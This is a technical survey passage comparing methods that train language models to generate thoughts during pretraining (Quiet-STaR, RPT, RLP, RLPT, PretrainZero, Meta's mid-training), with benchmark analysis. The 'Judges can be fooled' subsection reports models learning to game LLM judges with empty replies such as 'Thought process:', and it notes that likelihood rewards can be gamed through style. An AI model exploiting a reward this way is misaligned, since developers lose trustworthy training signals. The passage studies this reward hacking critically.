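In *Mining Hidden Thoughts from Texts*, Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2025) continued the pretraining of Google's Gemma2-9B on short scientific and legal texts, with thoughts written by the instruction-tuned version of the same model, so the generator and the student were the same size. Gemma2-9B scored 65.8% on MMLU before this training. Training on the scientific texts raised the score to 69.1% with thoughts added and 67.3% without, and training on the legal texts raised it to 68.1% and 66.7%. Training with thoughts still gave higher scores at equal numbers of training tokens.

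The generator had been through Google's post-training, though, so training on its thoughts could teach skills that the base model lacked. The test also gave every model worked examples containing thoughts in the same marked format, which only the models trained with thoughts had practised. Both factors could explain part of the gain, which was less than 2 points.

Kim and colleagues tested the objection that their generator helped only because it was much stronger than the student. They reasoned that, if so, a larger student should benefit less. They increased the student to 1.5 billion parameters and found that it benefited more. This counts against the simplest version of the objection, but the larger student had still been trained on only 200 million real tokens and remained far weaker than the generator. It may have benefited more because it was better at absorbing the generator's knowledge.

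They also point to earlier experiments in which Llama 3.1 8B Instruct trained on its own paraphrases of a small set of articles. It gained 16.6% on questions about the articles, compared with at most 3.5% from repeated training on the originals. Using a 70-billion-parameter model to generate the paraphrases instead of an 8-billion-parameter one brought little further benefit. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining*, train a model to write new documents related to those in its own corpus, then pretrain on both the original and new documents. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) notes that this design rules out distillation, since no stronger model is involved. Although these results concern paraphrases and new documents rather than thoughts, they make it more plausible that a model can learn more from its data by processing it further.

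Models can therefore improve somewhat without a stronger teacher, though the largest reported improvements used thoughts written by one. An experiment could settle how much the teacher matters by comparing self-written thoughts with the teacher's on the same documents, for a model already close to the teacher's level.

### The cost of generating thoughts

A developer who infers thoughts in advance only has to do so once and can reuse them. The amount of added text varies widely between studies. The figures below are for the scientific texts used by Ishibashi and colleagues, the 32-thought version from Kim and colleagues, and the annotated part of the corpus used by Que and colleagues.

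| Source | Original tokens | Tokens of added thoughts | Added per original token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ishibashi and colleagues | 36.8 million | 49 million | 1.3 |
| Kim and colleagues | 200 million | 2.2 billion | 11 |
| Que and colleagues | 23 billion | 19 billion | 0.8 |

These counts leave out the thoughts that a method generates and discards. Bootstrapping with eight candidates per chunk generates eight thoughts for each one kept and computes three probabilities for every candidate. Que and colleagues' method adds the fewest tokens, but it would still add about 8 trillion to a 10-trillion-token corpus. That figure excludes discarded attempts, and the method generates several notes for each position and many replacements for each part of a note.

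Training also takes more computation, because the model has to process the added thoughts. A developer with plenty of unused text might do better to use that computation to train on more documents. Generating thoughts makes most sense when good text is running out, or when a small share of the corpus contains most of the reasoning.

### Invented reasoning

A model that writes a thought after reading how a web page ends doesn't know what the writer was actually thinking, so it produces a plausible account of how someone could have reached that ending. This account can be wrong even when the ending is right.

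One of the published samples from Ishibashi and colleagues contains a reasoning error. The original text is a short algebra lemma about three nested number systems, F inside E inside K. Its first half is that a number with a certain property relative to F also has it relative to E, which is described as immediate from the definitions. The generated thought gives the reason as K containing F, but the correct reason is that E contains F. A few lines later, the thought gives the correct reason for the second half of the lemma. A student model trained on this text learns to predict the wrong argument and the correct one equally.

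Their legal sample has a different problem. The text explains why a court will remove pricing details from a published decision. The generated thought starts from the need to justify the removal, moves to a general argument about confidentiality, and then, after an "Aha!", arrives at harm to the companies' competitive position. This implies that the court decided first and looked for reasons afterwards, but there is no evidence of that in the court's text. A model trained on many such thoughts could learn to start with a conclusion and then look for a justification.

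Hindsight does the most damage where the text cannot be inferred from what comes before it. If a bakery's opening date is given as 1974, a thought that leads up to that date has to contain invented reasons, and training on it rewards the model for treating a guess as a deduction. Ruan and colleagues use weights that discourage such thoughts, and Que and colleagues try to avoid them by skipping sentences that the earlier text does not support.

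Que and colleagues also discard notes that reveal the passage they are meant to explain. Only about 0.05% of the 13-word sequences in the final notes appear word for word in the source document, which rules out extensive copying but not paraphrase. The method checks for leaks before rewriting the notes. The rewriting then favours whatever makes the passage easier to predict, so it could reintroduce hints.

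### Beyond mathematics

Ruan and colleagues tested their method on mathematical pages and problems, where intermediate steps are often missing and a correct answer is easy to recognise. A thought that supplies a missing calculation is clearly useful there, but the missing reasoning in a news report or a novel is harder to identify.

Gains on other subjects are encouraging but small. Gemma2-9B scored 68.3% on scientific questions after training on legal texts with added thoughts, compared with 66.2% after training on the same texts without the thoughts, which suggests that some of what it learned was general. Kim and colleagues provide further evidence, since they found lower loss on ordinary web pages, although they confirmed the improvement on only three fairly easy benchmarks.

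Que and colleagues' model got worse at programming, however, with accuracy falling by 1.8 to 2.7 points on all three coding tests. Their notes interrupted programs with paragraphs of English, and the model appears to have learned to do the same, mixing explanations into code that then failed to run.

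## Rewarding thoughts that help predict the next token

In reinforcement pretraining, the model writes its own thoughts during training and is rewarded when a thought helps it predict the text that follows. Quiet-STaR, Microsoft's RPT and NVIDIA's RLP all reward thoughts that help predict the next token or the next few tokens. Training on added thoughts, by contrast, teaches a model to imitate reasoning already in the corpus, without testing whether the model's own thoughts would have helped.

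### Quiet-STaR: a short thought after every token

*Quiet-STaR* (Zelikman et al., 2024) introduced the oldest of these methods, the Quiet Self-Taught Reasoner. After every token of a web page, the model writes a thought of fixed length, for example 16 tokens, between two special markers. Writing the thoughts one after another would be slow, so the model writes them in parallel, adding one token to each thought per round. An attention mask, which controls what the model can draw on at each point, lets each thought use the text before it and its own earlier tokens, but no other thought. A 256-token passage then takes 16 rounds instead of 4,096, although the model still produces all 4,096 thought tokens.

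A model that has never written such thoughts may predict worse after one than before it. Quiet-STaR therefore mixes the two predictions:

$$\log p_{\text{mix}} = w\,\log p_{\text{without}} + (1-w)\,\log p_{\text{with}}$$

A small added network sets the weight w separately at each position, so the model can mostly ignore a thought that doesn't help.

The reward measures how much better a thought predicts the upcoming text than the average of several thoughts written at the same position. Suppose, as before, that the true next token has a probability of 0.2 without a thought, 0.8 after one thought and 0.1 after another. With w = 0.5, the mixed probabilities are about 0.40 and 0.14, ignoring the rescaling that makes all token probabilities add up to 1. Their logarithms are −0.92 and −1.96, with an average of −1.44, so the better thought gets a reward of +0.52 and the worse one −0.52. Quiet-STaR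 drops negative rewards, so only the better thought leads to a policy-gradient update. In practice the reward covers several upcoming tokens, such as the next four or eight, so a thought can also get credit for helping to predict a word a little further on. The model also keeps training on the real text with a next-token loss.

In *Fast Quiet-STaR*, Huang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Mistral 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, using mathematical web pages as training text. They then tested the model zero-shot (without worked examples in the prompt) and had it answer directly. Accuracy rose from 35.4% to 45.3% on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, and from 4.9% to 9.8% on GSM8K. They note that a gain of about 10 points on CommonsenseQA takes only 0.2 million tokens of training text. The model is unlikely to have learned much about everyday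 life from so little text, so the training probably helped it use knowledge it already had.

The gains were larger with longer thoughts, but the model also took longer to produce its first token. The accuracy figures below are averages over four tests.

| Version of Mistral 7B | Thought tokens | Accuracy | Time to first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 32.0% | 0.028 s |
| Quiet-STaR | 8 | 34.5% | 0.305 s |
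| Quiet-STaR | 12 | 37.7% | 0.550 s |
| Quiet-STaR | 16 | 39.2% | 0.738 s |
| Fast Quiet-STaR, final stage | None | 41.0% | 0.028 s |

The version with 16-token thoughts also had a reward based on eight upcoming tokens instead of four, so the longer thoughts may not explain all of its lead.

The last row shows an attempt to keep the benefit of thoughts without the delay of generating them. Huang, Xiong and colleagues shortened the thoughts in stages, then trained the model to predict as well without a thought as it had with one. This version scored higher than any Quiet-STaR model in the table, but it also had more training, so the result doesn't show that writing thoughts is useless. Still, a model that does better on a test after this kind of training may not be reasoning in its thoughts during the test. The thoughts may have helped mainly by improving the predictions it makes without them.

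*Quiet-STaR* lists several limitations. Its experiments used a single 7-billion-parameter model, trained no model from scratch, and added a large amount of computation to every token.

### Microsoft's RPT: think, then name the token

Quiet-STaR's thoughts are no longer than a phrase. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025), from Microsoft, allows a full chain of thought but uses it at far fewer positions. It works as follows:

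1. A small model with 1.5 billion parameters reads each text and measures its own uncertainty at every position as entropy, which is zero when one token has all the probability and rises as the probability spreads over more tokens. The method keeps only the positions with high entropy.
2. At each of these positions, a 14-billion-parameter model receives the text so far. It writes a chain of thought and then names what comes next. It does this several times.
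3. A prediction earns a reward of 1 if it exactly matches the beginning of the real continuation and stops where a token ends. Any other prediction earns 0. A prediction longer than one token also counts if all of it matches.
4. GRPO compares the attempts at the same position and makes the tokens of the successful ones more likely.

The filter matters because most tokens are easy to predict. After "how many rolls are", the model can predict "left" without thinking, so it would be right on every attempt and learn nothing from GRPO.

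*Reinforcement Pre-Training* presents this as a way to turn ordinary text into a huge set of reinforcement-learning problems with no extra labelling. It also argues that the reward leaves little room for reward hacking, in which a model earns reward without doing what its developers intended, because there is no learned reward model to exploit. This holds for the model's answer, because the text determines the correct token, but less so for its thought, which can lead to the right token for a bad reason.

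The experiment was much narrower than the proposal. The 14-billion-parameter model was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a Qwen model that DeepSeek had already trained on long chains of thought from DeepSeek-R1, a model trained with reinforcement learning. The texts were 4,428 competition mathematics problems with their solutions. RPT therefore started with a model that could already reason at length and trained it on text where reasoning was unusually likely to help.

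Microsoft's researchers sorted the test tokens into easy, medium and hard by entropy. On hard tokens, the starting model was right 20.4% of the time when it predicted directly, compared with 23.8% for the RPT model after thinking. When the starting model had to think first, it predicted only 3.3% of even the easy tokens correctly. DeepSeek had trained it to solve problems, which is a different task from predicting the next token of someone else's solution.

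Given the low starting point, RPT mostly taught the model to think and still make the kind of prediction it could already make without thinking. Only the last 3.4 points on hard tokens are an improvement over direct prediction. The starting accuracy of 3.3% was still high enough to learn from, because a group of eight attempts contains a correct one about 24% of the time.

### Does RPT help later training?

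Better token prediction would matter more if it made the model easier to train on real problems, so Microsoft's researchers trained both models with RLVR. The RPT model then scored 58.3% and the original model 52.7%. But the researchers used only 256 training questions and 200 test questions. A score of around 55% on a test that small has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the 5.6-point gap is suggestive at most.

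Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) obtained the opposite result in *Reinforcement Mid-Training*, where they ran RPT as a baseline for their own method. After reinforcement learning on 4,096 mathematics problems, the RPT model scored 48.5% on 600 test problems, and the distilled model it started from scored 51.0%. This gap is also small enough to be chance, and a weak baseline would make the team's own method look better. Still, the two results together leave open whether RPT prepares a model for RLVR at all.

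On token prediction itself, their rerun agrees well with Microsoft's figures:

| Model and method | Easy tokens | Medium tokens | Hard tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled 14B model, direct prediction | 42.0% | 31.7% | 19.6% |
| Distilled 14B model, thinking first | 4.8% | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| RPT, thinking first | 48.7% | 35.8% | 23.0% |
| Qwen3-14B, direct prediction | 47.9% | 34.6% | 25.0% |

The RPT model generated an average of 872 tokens for each prediction. Qwen3-14B, a newer model of the same size, did about as well without generating any reasoning first, and slightly better on hard tokens. If better predictions are the only goal, using a better base model takes far less compute.

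Tian and colleagues kept the exact-match reward but shortened the thoughts during training, moved gradually from easy tokens to hard ones, and added the ordinary next-token loss on all the tokens that reinforcement learning did not use. Starting from the same distilled model, their method reached an average accuracy of 46.9% with thoughts of about 190 tokens, compared with 35.9% for RPT. Without the next-token loss, accuracy fell to 33.8%, slightly below RPT. Removing either of the other changes lowered accuracy less. Ordinary training on the surrounding text therefore seems to account for much of the advantage over RPT. The test texts were mathematics solutions like those in training, so this part of the gain may partly reflect familiarity with how such solutions are written.

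### What RPT's thoughts contain

Microsoft's researchers also compared the RPT model's thoughts with those the original model writes when it solves a problem. They sorted phrases into patterns such as making a hypothesis, drawing a deduction or breaking a problem into parts. The RPT model made hypotheses more than twice as often and drew deductions somewhat more often, while the original model broke problems down more often.

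They take this as a sign that RPT produces a different kind of reasoning from problem solving. The reasoning is different, but the comparison changes both the model and the task. Someone guessing the next word of a text will write "it might be" more often than someone solving an equation. The counts also don't measure how good the hypotheses were.

Tian and colleagues give the example of a math problem in which six students sit in a row and leave at random times. The problem is to find the chance that one of them has to pass another. The solution defines p as the probability that nobody has to, then continues "is the", and the next word is "probability". The RPT model writes 1,376 tokens in which it considers "probability", "number", "case", "reciprocal" and "same", changes its answer several times, and settles on "same". The model trained with Tian and colleagues' method predicts the right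 word in 165 tokens, because the passage is about probability and the sentence needs a noun.

Neither thought contains any mathematics, and mathematics would not have helped. The entropy filter selects positions where a small model's predictions are uncertain, which can happen because the next step is hard to calculate or because the writer could have phrased it in several ways. The reward doesn't distinguish between these cases, so in a text full of phrasing choices it trains a model to guess at wording. In a later experiment, thoughts trained with RPT's reward collapsed into templates.

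### NVIDIA's RLP: rewarding information gain

*RLP* changes both the reward and the part of the model's output that training adjusts. The model never has to name a token. It writes a thought c, and the reward is the rise in the log-probability of the true next token x:

$$r(c)=\log p_\theta(x\mid \text{text},c)-\log p_\phi(x\mid \text{text})$$

The second term is the baseline, the log-probability without a thought. It comes from a separate copy of the model, with parameters φ. After each training step, each parameter in the copy becomes 99.9% of its old value plus 0.1% of the current model's value, so closing half of a gap between the two models takes about 700 steps.

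The lag is a compromise between using the current model as the baseline and using a fixed copy. If the baseline were the current model, the measured gain could grow because the model had become worse at predicting without a thought. With a fixed copy, the gain could grow because the model had improved in general, even if its thoughts added nothing. A slowly updated copy stays close enough to the current model for a fair comparison and is harder to manipulate.

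At each position, the model writes a group of G thoughts. The advantage of thought i is

$$A_i=\frac{G}{G-1}\left(r_i-\bar r\right)$$

where r̄ is the average reward in the group. Take the two thoughts that change the probability of the true token from 0.2 to 0.8 and to 0.1. Their rewards are 1.39 and −0.69, with an average of 0.35, so they lie 1.04 above and below it. For two thoughts, G/(G − 1) is 2, which makes the advantages +2.08 and −2.08. The factor has the same effect as comparing each thought with the average of the others instead of with an average that includes itself.

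The no-thought baseline cancels out in this calculation because the same ln(0.2) is subtracted for both thoughts. The advantage is ln(0.8/0.1), and it would be the same if the baseline were 0.5. Two thoughts that both lower the probability, from 0.2 to 0.1 and to 0.05, still get advantages of +0.69 and −0.69. The update therefore teaches the model to write better thoughts than its usual ones, but it gives no direct signal about when to skip thinking. The developer can still use the baseline to check whether thinking helps on average.

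The update then directly changes only the probabilities of the thought tokens, with the usual clipping. RLP therefore uses only the part of the likelihood bound's gradient that improves the thoughts, and omits the ordinary next-token loss. Quiet-STaR keeps such a loss, and in RPT the predicted token is part of the sampled output, so reinforcement learning adjusts it too. RLP can still change the model's predictions indirectly, because the same parameters produce both the thoughts and the predictions. But an improvement after RLP can hardly come from memorising the training text, because the model never trains on that text directly. This makes RLP's results easier to interpret than Quiet-STaR's.

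*RLP* describes the reward as dense because any token in any document can provide one, but in the experiments, training used only one token per document. Like RPT's entropy filter, this reduces the number of tokens used for training, but RLP doesn't need a filter or a smaller model to run it.

### Exact match compared with information gain

Microsoft's reward depends on whether a sampled guess matches the next token, while NVIDIA's depends on the probability the model gives that token. Sampling makes the exact-match reward noisy. If two thoughts lead the model to give the correct token probabilities of 0.8 and 0.1, and the model makes one guess after each, the better thought gets the higher reward 72% of the time. In 26% of cases both guesses are right or both are wrong, so the model learns nothing from comparing them. In the remaining 2%, the worse thought gets the higher reward. NVIDIA's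 information-gain reward always ranks the two thoughts correctly because it uses the model's probabilities directly.

The difference is largest for unlikely tokens. Suppose a thought raises the probability of the true token from 0.01 to 0.05. If the model writes eight such thoughts and guesses after each one, all eight guesses are wrong 66% of the time, in which case GRPO makes no update. But each thought has an information gain of 1.61, more than the 1.39 for a thought that raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.8.

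That sensitivity has a drawback, though. A thought that doubles the probability of the next token earns 0.69 whether the probability goes from 0.05 to 0.10 or from 0.45 to 0.90. The first case is a vague hint, like "School arithmetic; expect a small whole number", while the second nearly settles the answer. Under exact match, the average reward rises by only 0.05 in the first case and by 0.45 in the second. Exact match is therefore better at ignoring vague hints, which are probably very common in web text.

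The two rewards also encourage different predictions when text could continue in several ways. Suppose a sentence about the bakery continues with "rolls" half the time, "buns" 30% of the time and "loaves" 20% of the time. A model that always predicts "rolls" is right 50% of the time, while one that predicts each word as often as it occurs is right only 38% of the time (0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04). Exact match therefore rewards always guessing the most likely word. A model judged by log-probability does best when its probabilities match the real frequencies, and is penalised heavily if it gives "buns" almost no probability. A model that must later write varied text needs realistic probabilities, so information gain seems the safer choice for training on a broad corpus. The difference matters much less on mathematics problems with one right answer.

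NVIDIA's researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B with each method, and RLP did better, but the choice of starting model favoured it. RPT had worked on a 14-billion-parameter model already trained extensively to write chains of thought, and even that model predicted few tokens correctly at first. A smaller base model without this training would probably earn an exact-match reward even less often, while RLP can learn from thoughts that never lead to a correct guess. The result therefore supports using information gain as the reward for training base models, but doesn't show which reward is better for a strong reasoning model.

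### RLP on Qwen3-1.7B

The main experiment used the base version of Qwen3-1.7B. RLP raised its average score on eight mathematics and science tests from 30.3% to 36.0%, a gain of 5.7 percentage points. *RLP* reports this as a 19% improvement, which is relative to the starting score.

The researchers then gave identical post-training to the RLP model, the base model and a model that had continued ordinary pretraining instead. The RLP model scored 42.5% and the one with continued pretraining scored 39.9%. The base model scored about 39.3%, based on the RLP model's reported 8% relative lead. The RLP model's lead over the base model had shrunk from 5.7 points to a little over 3. Part of the early gain probably came from the habit of writing out steps before answering, which post-training teaches to all three models. The gain that remained after post-training is better evidence for RLP than the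 larger gain before it.

Comparing RLP with continued pretraining on equal amounts of text favours RLP, because it ignores the computation used to generate thoughts. A separate experiment matched total computation instead. Each token of text in RLP took as much computation as 35 tokens of ordinary training, so RLP used 170 million tokens and continued pretraining used about 6 billion. RLP still scored higher, averaging 43.4% against 38.0%, so its advantage isn't merely the result of using more computation.

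The comparison at matched computation shows that RLP beats continued pretraining, but continued pretraining is a weak use of those resources. The Qwen model had already seen a vast amount of text, so another 6 billion tokens of next-token prediction probably would not change it much. Continued pretraining also barely helped in the main experiment. A developer could use the same computation to train on worked solutions or to run RLVR, both of which are known to improve mathematics scores quickly.

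The choice of model could also matter, since Qwen responded to reinforcement learning much better than Llama did in tests by Wang, Zhou and colleagues. If Qwen models can already write useful reasoning steps and only need training to do so more often, RLP would look more effective on them than on most base models. NVIDIA also tried RLP on its own 12-billion-parameter Nemotron model, which partly addresses this concern.

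Accuracy was low when the thoughts were limited to very few tokens, rose steeply as the limit increased, and then levelled off. This fits the idea that the thoughts help the model work out the next token, because a few dozen tokens are enough to name a topic but leave little room for a calculation. It doesn't prove it, since accuracy at a low limit may also suffer because thoughts are cut off mid-sentence. The benefit of longer thoughts helps explain why the method needs so much compute. If the model writes 16 thoughts of 1,000 tokens at one position, it generates 16,000 tokens to learn from a single token of the document.

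### What "pretraining" means in these methods

In every experiment so far, reinforcement learning came after next-token pretraining, although the names RPT and RLP suggest that it replaces next-token prediction or runs alongside it from the beginning. Zelikman and colleagues started from a finished Mistral model, and NVIDIA from a finished Qwen base model. *RLP* places its method in "the last phase of pretraining", and the compute-matched run used 170 million tokens, less than a thousandth of one percent of the 25 trillion used to train Nemotron 3 Nano.

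RPT began even later in training. Tian and colleagues object that the method "technically functions in a mid-training stage", because its starting model could already follow instructions and reason. Even "mid-training" places it too early, since the model had already been through a form of post-training. *LoopRPT* (2026), which adapts the approach to looped models, uses the same small set of competition problems.

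"Pretraining" in these names therefore describes the source of the reward, which is the next token of a text rather than an answer key. Unlike RLVR, this allows reinforcement learning on documents that contain no question. But the experiments provide little evidence about whether a model would reason differently if it had practised thinking from the first billion tokens.

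## Rewarding thoughts that help predict the next passage

Scoring a thought by how well it helps predict the next token makes the reward easy to compute, but also makes it depend on the writer's exact words. Several groups, including teams at Tencent and Meta, instead have the model predict a phrase, a sentence or a longer passage, and reward it for getting the content right.

### What goes wrong with a single token

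Suppose a model has read "The baker filled 4 trays with 6 rolls each and sold 9 before noon." and has to predict the next sentence, "That left 15 rolls for the evening." Multiplying 4 by 6 and subtracting 9 helps it predict only one word, "15". The word "rolls" is easy to guess without arithmetic, and arithmetic can't show whether the writer chose "evening" or "afternoon". Ranard (2026), in *Likelihood scoring for continuations of mathematical text*, argues that long reasoning doesn't particularly help predict most tokens. Predicting them better mostly means learning surface details, such as which synonym an author prefers.

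Correct reasoning can also earn no reward because of wording. If the document's next sentence is "That left 15 rolls for the evening" and the model predicts "So she had 15 left to sell", the meaning is nearly the same, but an exact-match reward for the next token would be 0. Counting matching words across the whole sentence doesn't solve the problem, because "That left 17 rolls for the evening" would score higher even though its number is wrong.

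A longer target makes each word choice matter less. But the number of reasonable continuations also grows with length, so a very long target is hard to score too. As a compromise, Ranard has models complete equations in technical papers, with 50 to 400 characters missing.

### Likelihood or a judge

One way to score a passage is to extend NVIDIA's information-gain reward from one token to many. The logarithm matters more here than it does for a single token. If a model gives each token in a 20-token sentence a probability of 0.30, the sentence has a probability of about 3.5 × 10⁻¹¹. A thought that raises each token's probability to 0.35 makes the sentence 22 times as likely but still leaves its probability close to zero. The log-probability rises by 3.1, which is a clear signal. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares several likelihood-based rewards and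 finds that only log-probability works well in every setting. Models trained with rewards based on raw probability made no progress on long answers.

*Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation* (Gurung and Lapata, 2025) used this kind of reward for fiction. The model reasons about the story so far and writes a plan for the next chapter. A frozen copy of the original model then measures whether the plan makes the real chapter more likely. Before training, the plans of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model did not help, with an average improvement of −0.06%.

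Alternatively, another language model can judge whether the prediction means the same as the real text. A good judge would accept "So she had 15 left to sell" and reject the sentence with 17, but it would still have to decide whether leaving out the evening matters. *Reinforced Fast Weights via Next-Sequence Prediction* (2026) instead scores the similarity between the hidden states for the predicted and real sequences, without using a judge, and can combine this score with a reward for an exact match.

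### Tencent's RLPT

*Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) introduced Tencent's RLPT, which uses a judge. It filters a text corpus and divides each document into segments, such as phrases, sentences or reasoning steps. The model then practises two tasks:

- In autoregressive segment reasoning, it sees the text so far, writes a chain of thought and predicts the next segment.
- In middle segment reasoning, it also sees the segment after the missing one.

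Suppose the baker's story continues "She sold 10 more and took the last 5 home." In the middle-segment task, the model can work out the missing 15 from the text before it or the text after it. The extra sentence also rules out many otherwise reasonable continuations, which makes the comparison with the real text fairer.

The judge compares the predicted segment with the real one, and the model earns a reward if their meanings are consistent. Tencent's researchers found that comparing the prediction with only the next segment was "overly strict". The model sometimes predicted several segments at once, so a correct prediction could fail because it continued past the next segment. They relaxed the comparison to allow these longer predictions.

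On Qwen3-4B-Base, RLPT raised scores by 3.0 points on MMLU, 5.1 on MMLU-Pro (a harder version of the same test), 8.1 on GPQA-Diamond, 6.6 on AIME 2024 and 5.3 on AIME 2025. Each AIME competition has only 30 problems, so 6.6 points is about two problems. The ACL 2026 version of *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2026) reports a 4.6% improvement for the larger Qwen3-8B-Base when RLPT is used for continued pretraining, and 3.4% when post-training follows.

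Tencent's researchers also found that performance kept improving as they used more compute for RLPT, and they expect further gains from more. That is encouraging for a method meant for very large corpora, but it doesn't show that RLPT uses compute better than another method would. RLPT's results include no comparison with SFT alone. Tang, Fang and colleagues (2026) later made that comparison in *Is Next-Chunk Reasoning RL Really Better than SFT?*

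### PretrainZero: choosing what to predict

Many of RLPT's segments need no reasoning. *PretrainZero* (2025), which appeared at ICML 2026, trains the model to choose which words to predict. Acting as the generator, the model reads a paragraph from Wikipedia and selects a few words to hide. The same model then acts as the predictor, which reads the paragraph with the gap, writes a chain of thought and fills in the missing words. In the baker's story, the predictor would need some arithmetic to recover "15", whereas "rolls" would be easy to guess.

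Training rewards the predictor role for filling gaps correctly and the generator role for choosing gaps that the predictor gets wrong, so the gaps should get harder as the predictor improves.

A generator trained only to make the predictor fail would hide arbitrary names and dates that can't be inferred from the rest of the paragraph. The predictor would fail on every attempt and learn nothing. The gaps therefore need to be difficult but sometimes solvable, and *PretrainZero* describes its intended targets as "reasonable and informative".

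The experiments started from base models of 3 to 30 billion parameters, with no SFT, reward model or labelled answers. For Qwen3-4B-Base, reinforcement pretraining lasted 2,000 steps. The table shows the improvement in percentage points straight after this training and after a later round of RLVR on general questions. SuperGPQA tests graduate-level knowledge in many subjects.

| Test | Gain before RLVR | Gain after RLVR |
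|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 8.43 | 2.35 |
| SuperGPQA | 5.96 | 3.04 |
| Mathematics average | 10.60 | 2.81 |

About half of the SuperGPQA gain remained after RLVR, compared with just over a quarter of each of the other two gains. As with NVIDIA's RLP, part of the early gain probably came from learning to write out steps, which later training teaches anyway. The 2 to 3 points left after RLVR are therefore better evidence for the method than the early gain.

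The large early gain in mathematics supports this explanation. Wikipedia contains few worked problems, so 2,000 steps of filling gaps in its text probably taught the model little new mathematics. More likely, the training made the model use mathematics it had already learned.

### Meta's thinking mid-training

Meta's *Thinking Mid-training* combines added thoughts with a judge-based reward. Meta applied it to Llama-3-8B, one of its own open models, in three steps:

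1. A stronger model, the annotator, reads ordinary pretraining text and inserts thoughts where the writer skipped some reasoning. In the baker's story, it might insert "4 × 6 = 24, less 9" before the second sentence.
2. Llama trains on the annotated text by SFT, which teaches it when to think and what to think about.
3. In reinforcement learning, Llama reads the beginning of a text, then writes its own thoughts and a continuation. It earns a reward if a judge finds the continuation equivalent to the real one.

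After RLVR, the average score over five benchmarks was 0.12 without mid-training and 0.38 with the full pipeline. Mid-training also improved the model's reasoning before RLVR.

Meta reports that the full pipeline performed more than twice as well as mid-training on the raw text. If this comparison uses the same average, the raw-text version scored below 0.19. In that case, extra training on the text explains at most 0.07 of the 0.26 gain, and the thoughts and reinforcement learning together explain at least 0.19.

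SFT and reinforcement learning contribute to that second amount in different ways. A base model rarely writes down a thought in the middle of a document, so without SFT the judge would have little to reward. But SFT alone teaches Llama to imitate the annotator's thoughts whether or not they help it. Reinforcement learning makes the thoughts that lead to good continuations more common.

The score of 0.12 is a weak baseline, since other Llama models have also responded poorly to reinforcement learning without mid-training. Wang, Zhou and colleagues solved this problem in mathematics by mid-training on suitable web pages and worked solutions, without using a judge. The comparison with raw text is therefore more informative than the threefold improvement, though it doesn't show whether annotated documents work better than equally good worked solutions.

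### Judges can be fooled

A judge that accepts bad predictions also rewards the thoughts behind them. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, noticed this kind of judging error when an RLVR run collapsed. The model had stopped solving problems and wrote only a few words, such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", which the judge marked as correct. On a set of general questions, the same 72-billion-parameter judge accepted "Thought process:" 67% of the time, even though it was given the reference answer.

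Zhao and colleagues largely fixed this weakness by training new judges on 20,000 additional examples of empty opening sentences, all labelled as wrong. Hiding the question from the judge also helped considerably. RLPT's reward comes from comparing two segments without a question, so it may already have some of this protection.

Neither remedy deals with vague predictions. "The baker then counted what was left" is consistent with the real sentence about 15 rolls, but it would also fit almost any other number. If the judge is lenient enough to reward it, the model could learn to make vague predictions, but a stricter judge would also reject some good paraphrases. Even without fooling the judge, a model can sometimes get the reward with hardly any reasoning, by correctly continuing the preceding text.

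A judge with known flaws can still work if the model rarely produces replies that exploit them. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model against seven judges in 36 runs. The model learned to exploit the judge in 12 of the 33 runs where the researchers had planted useless replies in its earlier fine-tuning data, and in none of the three runs without planted replies.

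However, all 12 cases involved hard problems, because GRPO gives a rewarded attempt a larger advantage when fewer attempts earn a reward. An empty reply that is the only one of eight attempts to earn a reward gets an advantage of +2.65, compared with +0.58 if it is one of six. Predicting a passage is often hard in the same way, because most attempts won't match what the writer wrote. A flawed judge could therefore be a bigger problem for RLPT and Meta's method than for training on easier questions.

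Likelihood rewards don't need a judge, but they can also be gamed. A thought could make the real text more likely by putting the scoring model in the right style, without predicting anything. Ranard tested for this with 1,363 equations from 138 recent physics and mathematics papers. Three commercial models wrote forecasts of the missing parts, and two open models scored how much they helped. All the forecasts helped more than an equal amount of text from earlier in the paper, and within each model family, more reasoning led to better forecasts.

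Ranard then fine-tuned a scorer to make better use of the earlier text alone. Forecasts by GPT-5.5, a strong OpenAI model, still beat this baseline, but those by the much smaller GPT-5.4 nano did not. So the score measures something beyond style, at least for strong models. But Ranard did not train any model on this reward, and reinforcement learning would push a model to find shortcuts much more strongly than these models were pushed.

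### Help from a stronger model

Meta's result could also come from distillation. The comparison with raw text can't rule this out, because the raw text contained nothing written by the annotator. Distillation isn't a drawback when the goal is to pass on a stronger model's behaviour, as when Meta uses stronger models to rewrite and judge pretraining text for safety and factuality.

A judge gives the model at most one bit of information per attempt, a yes or a no, whereas an annotator may supply hundreds of tokens of reasoning for a single document. RLPT's gains are therefore harder to explain as copying than Meta's, even if its judge is stronger than the model being trained. PretrainZero uses neither a judge nor an annotator, so it provides the cleanest evidence that predicting passages can help without a teacher. Its surviving gains are the smallest of the three, but the comparison is loose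 because the models and tests differ.

### One text, many possible continuations

*From P(y|x) to P(y)* (2026) raises the more basic objection that raw text provides no objective way to verify a prediction, so methods of this kind have to rely on what it calls a "pseudo-reward". A corpus contains only the continuation the writer chose, though many others may have been just as valid. If the baker's story continued "She gave the rest to her neighbour", a model that correctly calculated 15 and wrote about the evening's customers would receive no reward.

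A judge solves only part of this problem. It can accept different wordings of the same event, but it has to reject a different event. Like exact match on single tokens, it therefore favours a model that always predicts the most common event, which is poor training for writing stories.

Likelihood rewards handle this better because a plan can earn a reward without naming the right event, as long as it raises the probability of the real text. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) makes this point about the next-chapter reward, which measures support for the real chapter without assuming it is the only acceptable one. Ranard replies that a single comparison between two forecasts may be unfair, but better forecasters should still score higher over many examples.

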